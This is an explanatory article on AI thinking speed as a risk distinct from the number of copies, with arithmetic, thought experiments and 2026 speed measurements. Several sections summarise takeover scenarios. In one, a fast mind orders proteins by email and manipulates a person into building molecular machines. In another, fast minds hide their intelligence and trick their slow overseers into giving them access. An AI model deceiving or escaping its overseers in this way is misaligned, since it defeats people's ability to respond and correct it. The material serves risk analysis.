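# AI thinking speed as a danger distinct from the number of AI copies

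## Faster copies and more copies

An AI system's thinking speed is how quickly one running copy gets through a chain of reasoning in real time. It is separate from the number of copies. An operator with a lot of computing power can run many copies that each think at about human speed, or a few that think many times faster, and the total amount of thinking per day can be the same. Some writers on AI risk consider running faster copies a danger in its own right, because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake and respond.

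Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The way these models produce text explains why their speed and the number of copies can vary separately.

### One token after another

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the user waits while they generate those reasoning tokens, which don't appear in the answer.

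Most models produce one token at a time. *Optimus* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model computes the next token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, adds that token to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. The computer cannot start on token 500 until it has token 499. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 rounds, and the time needed grows in proportion to the reply's length.

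Some newer models loosen this rule. A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of tokens together, keeps those it is confident enough about, and repeats the process on the rest. When Wei and colleagues ran such a model on blocks of 32 tokens, it kept an average of 3.8 per round. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of just under 20 per round across seven benchmarks. But the rounds still happen one after another, and each new block builds on the blocks before it, so tokens per second remains a usable measure of how fast such a model does dependent work.

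### What a copy is

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own chain of steps. The model's weights are a large file of numbers set by training, so starting another instance takes no further training, only memory and time on a chip. Steinhardt (2023) points out in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* that an organisation that has trained a model can already run a great many instances of it, since training runs many copies in parallel. Because the instances share identical weights, an improvement that one gains through further training can be copied to all the others at once.

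Copies of a model running on the same chip can share one set of weights in memory, with each copy handling its own request. In each round the chip reads the weights once, applies them to the whole batch of requests, and moves each request forward by one token. Erdil (2025) shows in *Inference economics of language models* that, in the simplest case of a single chip, an extra request does not slow the others as long as the arithmetic for the batch takes no longer than reading the weights. Wei and colleagues found much the same on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, running a model with about eight billion weights. Total output rose almost in proportion to the number of requests while the delay for each one hardly changed, and the chip came near its limit only at around 512 simultaneous requests.

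Two instances of the same model share every weight but differ in the text each has produced. When they work on different tasks, neither sees the other's working notes unless someone arranges for them to exchange messages. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future population of AI copies that can work independently on unrelated tasks or together on a shared one. He lists the number of copies and the speed of each as separate properties.

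### Speed, count and throughput

Serial speed is how fast a single instance gets through steps that each depend on the one before, and engineers usually give it in output tokens per second. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a paper on how to divide the work of running a model among many chips, uses the name "tokens per second per user" and defines it as one divided by the delay between successive tokens. A delay of 20 milliseconds thus makes 50 tokens per second. Instance count is how many instances run at the same time. Throughput is the output of all of them together:

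throughput = serial speed × instance count

The distinction between faster copies and more copies matters when reading figures about AI systems, because a data centre can produce an enormous number of tokens per second while each user sees text appear at a modest rate. Erdil gives a similar warning about one of his own charts, where "tokens per second" in one place means the total demand of all users and in another means the rate that one user sees.

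Clock time is time as people outside the system experience it. Suppose one operator runs 100 instances at human pace, so each finishes a task about as quickly as a person would, and another runs one instance at 100 times that pace. Suppose also that all the instances are equally competent and work around the clock.

| | 100 instances at human pace | One instance at 100 times human pace |
|---|---|---|
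| Work done per clock day | 100 days' worth | 100 days' worth |
| 100 unrelated one-day tasks | All finish together at the end of the day | One finishes about every 14 minutes |
| One chain of 100 one-day steps, each needing the result of the last | 100 days | One day |

The two operators take the same time on unrelated tasks, such as checking 100 separate contracts. On a chain of tasks, the operator with 100 instances at human pace is slower, because the second step has to wait for the first no matter which instance does it. Someone repairing a complicated piece of software, for example, often cannot see the next fault until they have fixed the current one, so 99 more repairers would mostly have nothing to do. Only the single fast instance finishes the chain in a day.

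Real projects combine work that can be divided among copies with work that can't. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, states that more researchers speed up research only as far as they can divide it into different useful tasks, carry these out at the same time and recombine the results. Two teams that independently write the same paper have produced one paper's worth of knowledge. Where a project can't be divided this way, thinking faster helps but adding copies does not.

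The example leaves out the time most tasks spend waiting for experiments, other people or slow machines, which faster thinking does not shorten. It also assumes that an operator can swap 100 slow instances for one fast one without loss. In practice, running instances faster reduces their total throughput, and Erdil's model is meant to calculate by how much.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed from numbers well before language models made the distinction practical. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take.

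A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem to have nearly stopped. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup drifts towards the carpet for hours, and the mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup lands.

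The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Large companies are a weak version of this. *Are corporations superintelligent?* observes that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs can be divided into pieces that one person can do. But a company could not write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hired.

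A quality superintelligence can think things that humans in practice cannot, no matter how fast they think or how many of them there are. The usual comparison is between humans and other animals, since chimpanzees would not develop algebra even if they had more time or there were more of them.

The same model can run as a few fast copies, which gives it speed, or as many slow ones, which gives it collective intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, collective intelligence needs a task that can be split into parallel parts, usually loses more to communication between the parts, and cannot deliver a single item as quickly. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.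 The contrast does not depend on the extreme speeds in Bostrom's examples. It also applies to an AI system of ordinary ability that runs at several times the pace of the people around it.

### Response time

Response time is the clock time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. An AI system's speed does not directly affect it, because it depends on how fast people read and think, when they sleep and how long it takes to gather the right people. Organisations are often slower than the individuals in them. The *Superintelligence 5* guide gives the example of a shop, where an employee can stop someone stealing chewing gum as fast as any individual could, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

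The worry about speed is that an AI system will do more work each hour while people take just as long to respond. Suppose a person needs an hour to notice that an instance has gone wrong and stop it. In that hour, an instance working at human speed does one hour of work on its mistaken course, while an instance working at 100 times human speed does 100 hours of work, with each part building on the parts before.

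A hundred instances at human pace would also do 100 hours of work in that hour, but none would get further along its own plan than a person could. The worry about speed is how far one line of action gets before anybody can interrupt it.

Steinhardt makes the point through supervision. If a model can do only a fixed amount of work before a person has to reset or steer it, running the model faster means it needs that person sooner. At ten times human speed, a model that needs checking after every task that would take a person ten hours needs checking every hour.

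Amodei raises the same concern at the scale of nations. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world. He says this country would have a time advantage over everyone else because its inhabitants think and act so much faster, and he treats that advantage as additional to the country's size and talent. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* similarly treats the size of a workforce and the amount of serial time it has as separate variables when comparing imaginary companies.

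### Too much to read

Running many copies raises a different worry, that together they can produce more than people are able to read. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes this problem for someone running several coding agents at once, an agent being a model that carries out a task by itself through a series of actions. Somebody has to check each agent's work and reconcile it with whatever the others have changed, and Osmani calls the human "the slow serial component" of such a system. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, see the same imbalance in the New Zealand government's plans to have AI make up for a much smaller public service. They write that generating material is cheap and fast, while good checking takes human effort that an organisation has to budget for.

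The amount of reading depends on throughput, so 100 instances at human pace and one instance at 100 times human pace produce the same amount. A very fast instance can therefore create problems of both volume and speed. Adding reviewers helps more with volume. If 100 unrelated reports arrive in a day, 100 reviewers can take one each. But if one instance completes 100 dependent steps in a day, a reviewer who starts at step 60 has to understand much of what came before, and extra reviewers do little to shorten the time a single decision takes.

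According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a few years ago a model counted as fast enough if it produced text about as quickly as a person could read it. That standard no longer applies because models now reason at length and work inside long automated loops, where most of the text goes to another step of the program instead of a human reader.

### Why a capability test can miss both

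AI developers and outside evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. The evaluator gives the model a task and usually records whether it succeeds. The result depends on the model's weights, its tools and how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. It does not normally depend on how many other copies are running, or on how fast the model generates tokens unless the test has a time limit. The operator chooses the speed and the number of copies afterwards. Steinhardt notes that an operator can run the same model faster by accepting a lower total output.

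Neither danger requires a brilliant model. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* considers a period when the available systems are individually unremarkable but can run in very large numbers, and how far they could instead be run fast, doing one piece of work after another. A model with the skill of a competent bookkeeper would pass every test for dangerous abilities because it has none. Ten thousand instances of it at human pace would do ten thousand days of bookkeeping every day, most of which nobody would check. One instance at 100 times human pace that misreads a rule on Monday evening could build more than a month of accounts on that mistake by the time the office opens on Tuesday.

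## Thought experiments and arithmetic on fast minds

The examples that first drew attention to thinking speed are much more extreme than a bookkeeping model running at 100 times human pace. Many start at 10,000 times, and one goes into the billions. Most predate language models. Several also make the fast mind more intelligent, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from intelligence.

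### A million times faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a danger to humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, he argues that physics allows a brain of the same size and temperature as a human one to compute a million times as fast. The fastest neurons on record fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off more than a million times the heat that physics requires for an ordinary computing step at room temperature. A human mind running a million times as fast would live through a year in 31 seconds and a thousand years in eight and a half hours.

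The calculation sets a physical limit but doesn't show whether anybody could build such a brain. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that transistors switch about 25 million times as fast as neurons, an even larger ratio, but that heat already keeps ordinary processors well below the speeds their circuits could reach.

Yudkowsky then asks how such a fast mind could affect a slow world. In his sketch, it works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, emails orders to commercial laboratories that make molecules, and gets somebody to mix the vials when they arrive. The mixture assembles itself into simple molecular machines, which build better ones. He guesses that this would take about a week, which the fast mind would experience as some 19,500 years. Laboratory work and deliveries take up nearly all of that week. The goal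 is what he calls rapid infrastructure, equipment that can change the physical world at something closer to the mind's own pace. Once the mind has this equipment, events move on its timescale and people have no time to respond.

He says that he made up the scenario. It assumes that the mind can solve a scientific problem that no one had solved in 2008, and that molecular machines of this kind are possible. AlphaFold, an AI system, has since made the breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold, without thinking a million times faster than a human. Getting from there to machines that build machines remains conjecture.

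### The slow aliens

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes humans the fast minds. The stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and the changes carry a message. It lasts a month and a half and holds about four million bits, which turn out to be a single frame of a film. The next frame comes ten years later. The people of this Earth, whose average IQ is 140, spend each decade studying one frame. By the second frame they have worked out the geometry of the world in the film, and by the third they have a good partial account of its physics. To test their theories, they show bright students the first 32 rows of a frame and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

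Thousands of years later, the humans realise that the aliens are slow and not very clever, and that Earth is probably a simulation running on the aliens' computer. They hide their intelligence, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, order proteins from alien laboratories and trick one of the aliens into mixing the vials. The plan takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

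That makes the humans about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. They need half an hour of alien time to study the aliens and win them over, and another five minutes to learn how their network works. They spend a century on the protein problem, which is about a twentieth of a second to the aliens. Yudkowsky doesn't account for the rest of the three days, but lab work and deliveries must take up most of it, so physical steps limit how quickly the humans can act.

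The story is poor evidence about speed alone, because its humans are also cleverer than the aliens, number in the billions, and keep to one secret plan for half a billion years. In the last line, Yudkowsky credits both thinking better and thinking faster.

### The world from inside a fast mind

Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon comes closer to isolating speed, because the emulated mind is an ordinary human one. If it ran a million times as fast as a biological brain, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The *Superintelligence 5* guide gives his reasons for thinking that machines could reach such speeds, which are that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. His example assumes that someone can emulate a human brain, which nobody has done.

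*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* reaches the same ratio of a million by supposing that a brain-like circuit needs about a thousand clock cycles per thought and runs billions of cycles a second. A mind on that circuit would see a person walking to work much as we see grass growing. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the planet, which would feel like more than 18 hours to this mind. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with these delays by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where things respond faster. It would still spend most of its time waiting whenever its work depended on the outside world.

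### Fast before smart

Gwern makes a case closer to present technology in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, arguing that AI systems could become much faster than people without becoming much more intelligent. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, and no law of nature limits minds to human speed. Gwern lists ways to speed up a task that a model on specialised hardware finished in 1,500 milliseconds. Engineers could design programming languages that need fewer tokens, cut wasteful steps out of the model's reasoning, train smaller models to imitate larger ones, or wire one model's weights directly into a chip. If all these savings combined, Gwern would not be surprised to see the task take 10 milliseconds, about as long as a virtual-reality headset takes to redraw the scene when its wearer moves.

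The estimate assumes that the savings combine and that a model keeps its ability after being cut down so much. Gwern expects to recover some of the lost ability by running ten copies and keeping the best answer. Gwern is also unsure whether anyone would need this, since it is hard to think of a complicated program that someone needs in a few milliseconds rather than a few tens of milliseconds.

Control theory, the study of how one system steers another, gives the reason to care about speed anyway. Speed, accuracy and intelligence can partly replace one another, so a crude robot arm can do surprising things if its controls are fast enough. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors because it sees which shape the opponent is forming and picks the one that beats it. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, was superhuman at moving individual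 units almost instantly, and researchers find this such an unsatisfying way to win that they try to limit their systems' speed. These machines could win without being clever because they had slower opponents and could act as soon as they had decided. Gwern adds that the advantage of speed has limits, and that a slightly smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

### Adding waiting to Amdahl's law

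The time chamber in Gwern's other essay, borrowed from a Japanese cartoon, comes closest to testing speed by itself. Two people live in a sealed room for a year while one day passes outside, a speed ratio of 365. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. The people inside can't order a missing part, ask an expert a question or try out a prototype on customers. A software company that sent its programmers in would have a year's worth of fixes the next day, but would still have to test, review and distribute them at the usual pace. The chamber is most useful where rivals are racing for the same prize, as when investment firms look for the same trading strategy.

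Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe how much a computer gains from extra processors. Extra processors shorten only the steps that can run at the same time. If a fraction *s* of the work must run in order and *N* processors share the rest, the job runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast. If a quarter of the work must run in order, the job can't run more than four times as fast, however many processors are added.

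The law extends to AI instances if waiting time and the speed ratio go into it:

clock time = W + A/S + B/(S × N)

Here W is waiting time, A is the thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and B is the thinking that instances can divide among themselves. All three are in days, and for A and B these are the days one person would need. S is the speed ratio and N is the number of instances. More instances shorten only the last term, while a higher speed ratio shortens both thinking terms, and neither changes W.

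Suppose a project involves 20 days of waiting, 20 days of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 60 days of thinking that can be split among instances. One instance working at human pace needs 100 days. The table compares this with three arrangements that have equal total throughput, and also shows the results if the project needs only one day of waiting.

| | 20 days of waiting | 1 day of waiting |
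|---|---|---|
| One instance at human pace | 100 days | 81 days |
| 100 instances at human pace | 40.6 days | 21.6 days |
| 10 instances at 10 times human pace | 22.6 days | 3.6 days |
| One instance at 100 times human pace | 20.8 days | 1.8 days |

With 20 days of waiting, the single fast instance finishes in about half the time that 100 human-paced instances need. With one day of waiting, it finishes in a twelfth of the time. It finishes 19.8 days sooner in both cases, because the gap comes entirely from the dependent thinking.

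Whether 19.8 days matter for safety depends on how long people take to respond. Suppose they need two weeks to notice that the project is harmful and stop it. If the project includes only one day of waiting, they stop the 100 human-paced instances a week before the end, but the fast instance finishes long before they can act. If it includes 20 days of waiting, they stop either arrangement in time. If people needed a month, the fast instance would finish before they could stop it even with the longer wait, but the 100 slow ones would not. So speed can matter with either wait, but its advantage over numbers is greatest when there is little waiting, and only then can a fast instance finish the project within a couple of days.

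Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. Ten instances at ten times human speed finish only 1.8 days after one instance at 100 times human speed. Speeding up the single instance from 100 times to a million times would save less than one more day. For a project like this one, the huge speedups in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's examples would save little more time than a 100-fold speedup.

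Suppose the one day of waiting is spent on human review. For a single instance at human pace, the review takes one day out of 81, a delay operators would easily accept. At 100 times human pace, it takes more than half of the 1.8 days. Gwern describes how, as the time the machine spends on a job approaches zero, the human's part becomes nearly all of the total, and competition pushes operators to replace the human. Faster instances therefore leave people less time to respond and give operators a reason to stop consulting them.

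The formula ignores that an instance can think about other parts of the project while it waits for a result, so some of the thinking may add nothing to the clock time. It also treats one fast instance and 100 slow ones as equally expensive, which they aren't, and assumes that B divides perfectly. In the discussion under the *Superintelligence 5* guide, one commenter reports that, by their own count, significant advances in science and technology per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blames the difficulty of organising so many people. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. A few fast minds would avoid much of the trouble if poor organisation is to blame, but they would face the same hard problems as everyone else if the easy discoveries have gone. Both sides offer only rough counts and anecdotes.

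### Experiments take calendar time

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that this line of argument overrates thinking. His essay *Thinkism*, published on his website The Technium, is named for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He takes a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI orders proteins by email and has nanotechnology within days, and predicts that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the published research, because the answer isn't there. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A faster simulation of a cell would still have to be checked against a real cell, which grows at its own rate. An intelligence that runs no experiments, Kelly writes, "can have thoughts but not results". *The Thinkism Fallacy*,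 a shorter version of the argument, adds that imagination or persistence often succeeds where the smartest people have failed.

Kelly claims that W in the formula is large for the problems people most want to solve. His examples of ageing, cancer, nuclear fusion and particle physics support him, but they all need slow experiments or enormous equipment. A project that is mostly writing software or persuading people by email may involve much less waiting.

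In his story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky gives a different reply, that W can shrink because a mind that thinks longer about each observation needs fewer of them. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He notes that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and that human science gets far less than that from its data. But he doesn't demonstrate his claim, and the scientists in the story succeed because he wrote it that way. Considering a theory is also different from knowing that it is true, and Kelly's physicists need their collider to find that out.

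In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined millions of AI copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and asked what would hold them back. He thinks shortages of other things will limit what intelligence can do, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. He lists the slow pace of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and limits set by people, such as clinical trial rules. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. Because each experiment often builds on the last, a cure for cancer may need a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

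Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen. An AI might, for example, invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, which would shorten the waiting. He thinks major biological discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and his evidence includes the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind it, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it on any gene. More or better thinking might well have shortened that delay. But Amodei also says that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. Many AI instances working at human speed could therefore divide up the work and make these independent discoveries about as soon as a few fast instances would. His case for rapid progress in biology thus rests mainly on having many able researchers, and speed adds less.

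Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but argues that human failings and legal constraints will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

That may be right about medicine and still be a poor guide to danger. A new drug has to wait for trials and approval, but somebody making a poison skips both. Amodei notes that an aligned AI, one that does what its designers intend, would not want to break laws or harm people to get round such limits, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". Cells grow no faster for a criminal than for a drug company, so the physical delays remain. But the delays that people impose slow only those who respect them, so a harmful project can involve much less waiting than a beneficial one in the same field.

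### Speed against quality

These thought experiments all assume that somebody will want to run minds far faster than humans think. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts it. In an online exchange when GPT-4 was new, he argued that operators must trade thinking speed against thinking quality, and that there is no fundamental reason for them to favour speeds far beyond a human's. GPT-4 produced text more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but many people preferred it because its answers were better. Barnett expected people to accept slower models in return for better ones when making important decisions, such as a chief executive's. He guessed, speculatively by his own account, that AI systems doing the most complex work would settle within 10 to 100 times human speed, and that for some of it they might think more slowly than people.

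His critic replied that this could hardly last once AI was driving very rapid growth. If the economy doubled every few weeks, firms would have to design and build physical things extremely fast, and the thinking behind that work would have to be faster still. The critic also expected many users to prefer much faster models well before then. Barnett agreed that people already want speed above all for some jobs, such as simple arithmetic.

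The critic's argument depends on a growth rate that no economy has come near. Barnett's depends on which of two early models buyers chose, and buyers can choose differently once the slower model is no longer the better one. The disagreement matters less for safety than it first appears, because Barnett's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is the same as Amodei's, and in the worked example a tenfold speedup already gives most of the saving from extra speed. Someone who thinks a mind running a million times faster than a human is a fantasy can still accept nearly all of the arithmetic.

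Most buyers may also prefer quality, while a few have strong reasons to prefer speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. A trader a nanosecond slower than a rival may lose most of the trades, and better judgement doesn't help after the price has moved.

### The same mistakes, sooner

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, called a human mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Yudkowsky's chapter quotes him asking whether a dog whose mind was sped up enough to live through a thousand years would ever understand anything the way a person does. It obviously would not. By the same reasoning, speeding up a language model that can't solve a problem will usually just make it fail sooner, and a misunderstanding that ruins its work at human pace will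 also ruin it at 100 times that pace.

In his answer, as reported in the *Superintelligence 5* guide, Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it can do by first building something more capable. He thinks that speed, collective intelligence and quality have the same indirect reach because each could lead to the others. A fast enough human-level mind might use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a better one. But this requires a mind that is already capable of AI research, which Vinge's dog is not, and much of that research may consist of experiments that the mind would have to wait for.

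Speed makes a system's existing skills more dangerous, even if it adds no new ones. A thief who can open only one kind of lock can get through far more doors before anyone notices if he works 100 times as fast.

Gwern's time chamber also shows how isolation can hinder a fast thinker. Research is partly social, and people working alone easily go down blind alleys, reinvent standard results or make small mistakes that ruin the work. They can waste a month this way, or a whole year in the chamber. Gwern points out that an AI system connected to the internet is much less isolated than people in the chamber. But people still answer its questions at human speed, so a fast instance gets less correction per day's worth of thinking than a human employee would.

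Other instances could act as critics at the same speed, which is an advantage of having several copies. An operator could combine this with speed by running ten copies at ten times human pace. Gwern warns, however, that picking the best of many attempts gains little when the attempts are all alike. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may well accept the same wrong assumption.

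## AI output speed measured against human thought

The speed ratios in these thought experiments, from ten to 60 billion, were all assumptions. Calculating a real one requires measuring how fast a model produces text and how fast a person thinks. Human thinking speed is harder to measure because thought can't be timed directly.

### How fast people think

In an appendix to his 2023 essay, Steinhardt gives figures for how fast people speak, read and listen. The first two come from a 2009 review by the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton, which puts normal speech at 120 to 200 words a minute and skilled reading at 250 to 350. Steinhardt uses 160 and 300. The speaker's pace normally limits listening, but people can follow recordings played at twice the normal speed or more, so he puts listening at about 400 words a minute.

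Speaking and reading rates are a poor guide to the speed of thought, because a speaker has to form each word with the mouth and a reader follows ideas that somebody else has already worked out. For inner speech, Steinhardt uses an experiment by the psychologist R. J. Korba. Volunteers solved short verbal problems in silence, reported the words that had gone through their minds, and then put the same solution into full sentences. The reported words were clipped, like "coat, no, kitchen" from someone hunting for their keys, and came to about 380 for each minute spent solving the problem. The full sentences came to about 4,200 words for each minute of that time.

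Both figures depend on what people remember of their own thoughts a moment later. The figure of 4,200 words a minute comes from short puzzles, and it is the number of words a person would need to explain a minute of thinking, not the number they say in their head. At that rate, an eight-hour day of thinking would come to two million words, or about twenty novels, so the figure is better read as a peak than as a working pace.

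*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates how many different things a person could have done in a given time and expresses the answer in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. Because English is predictable, each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded requires first memorising one of about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which takes 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find rates near 10 bits a second in many unrelated activities, although the senses take in about a billion. Their estimate is more reliable than Korba's because it doesn't depend on people remembering their own thoughts, but it measures only thinking that ends in an action.

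Steinhardt puts human thinking speed at 380 words a minute, because reading, listening and condensed inner speech all happen at close to that rate. To compare this with model output, he counts four tokens for every three words.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing (10 bits a second) | 120 | 2.7 |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 |
| Inner speech, condensed | 380 | 8.4 |
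| Inner speech, spelled out | 4,200 | 93 |

Steinhardt suspects that 1.5 tokens per word, or even 2, would be more realistic. At 2 tokens per word, every human rate in the last column would be 50% higher.

### How fast models write

In April 2023, Steinhardt and a colleague asked several models to count upwards from 1, stopped them after a set number of tokens between 100 and 1,900, and fitted a line to the times. The slope gives the time per token, excluding the delay before a reply begins. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, or 8.2 a second, almost exactly Steinhardt's figure for human thought. GPT-3.5 was more than three times as fast. The smallest open model they tested, with 70 million weights, reached about 530 tokens a second on a single chip. In 2023, high speeds were available only from models too small to do much with them. In the same family of open models, one ten times larger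 ran about four times slower.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, also leaves out the initial delay. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* defines output speed as the tokens received each second after the first piece of the reply arrives. The company measured GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in summer 2026, at 102 tokens a second.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs the same model at up to 750 tokens a second on chips from Cerebras. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, roughly half the independent reading. The company may have compared its best fast reading with a slow standard one, or the standard service may have run at different speeds on different days. Measured against the independent reading, Ultrafast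 is about seven times as fast as the standard service. The 750 figure is OpenAI's own claim about a service that only selected customers could use at first.

Other large models in ordinary service fall in the same range. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78 tokens a second for the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but doesn't name who measured it. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, states that Ultrafast runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, based on speeds reported by Artificial Analysis. That would put Fable 5 at about 68 tokens a second.

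Customers can also pay for intermediate speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on the model's launch, puts the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly 150 tokens a second, which agrees with Er's statement that Ultrafast is five times as fast as that mode.

Independent measurements confirm that large models can run at speeds of this order. Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to Artificial Analysis data reported in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026). That was 6.7 times as fast as the best service using GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI, and 23 times as fast as the average one, which therefore ran at about 43 tokens a second.

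The highest independent figure comes from much more favourable conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis recorded Gemma 4 31B producing 3,431 tokens a second on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips built for fast output. The model has 31 billion weights and fits inside one rack. The rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the services in the comparison were serving the public. The fastest of those services reached 870 tokens a second. Nvidia also showed the same model running at 10,996 tokens a second on stage, but its vice-president of hardware told the audience that this figure was self-reported. Nobody presented a speed for a trillion-weight model on the rack.

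By late 2026, very fast service was available beyond a few chosen companies. OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that subscribers to the most expensive plans can switch on an Ultrafast mode, which generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as standard service. That is much smaller than the multiple of 14 OpenAI gave in August, but without a speed in tokens per second, it is unclear whether the fast mode became slower or the standard one faster.

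### The speed ratio

The ratio of model speed to human speed varies by a factor of eleven, depending on which kind of inner speech is used to measure human thought.

| Model and service | Tokens a second | Against condensed inner speech | Against spelled-out thought | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 | 0.09 | Steinhardt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 6 | 0.6 | Implied by OpenAI |
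| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 102 | 12 | 1.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | 8 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 116 | 11 | Artificial Analysis, via Miller |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 407 | 37 | Artificial Analysis, via Tom's Hardware |

The better comparison depends on what the tokens contain. A model that reasons before it answers writes out many steps that a person would skip, so its reasoning is closer to spelled-out thought. If the tokens are finished work, such as a contract or a computer program, even the condensed rate overstates human speed, because people can't type 380 words a minute. At 750 tokens a second, a model is about 280 times as fast as an expert typist. Steinhardt raises both problems himself, noting that models also write things that would take people much longer, and that they use more words than people do for the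 same task.

Nobody can say with confidence that a model on ordinary service in 2026 thinks faster than a person. The ratio of model speed to human speed is somewhere between a half and twelve, and it depends more on which human rate is used than on which model. Ultrafast is faster than a person on every measure. Even if a word takes two tokens, which raises the human rates in tokens per second, Ultrafast still runs at five times the speed of spelled-out thought.

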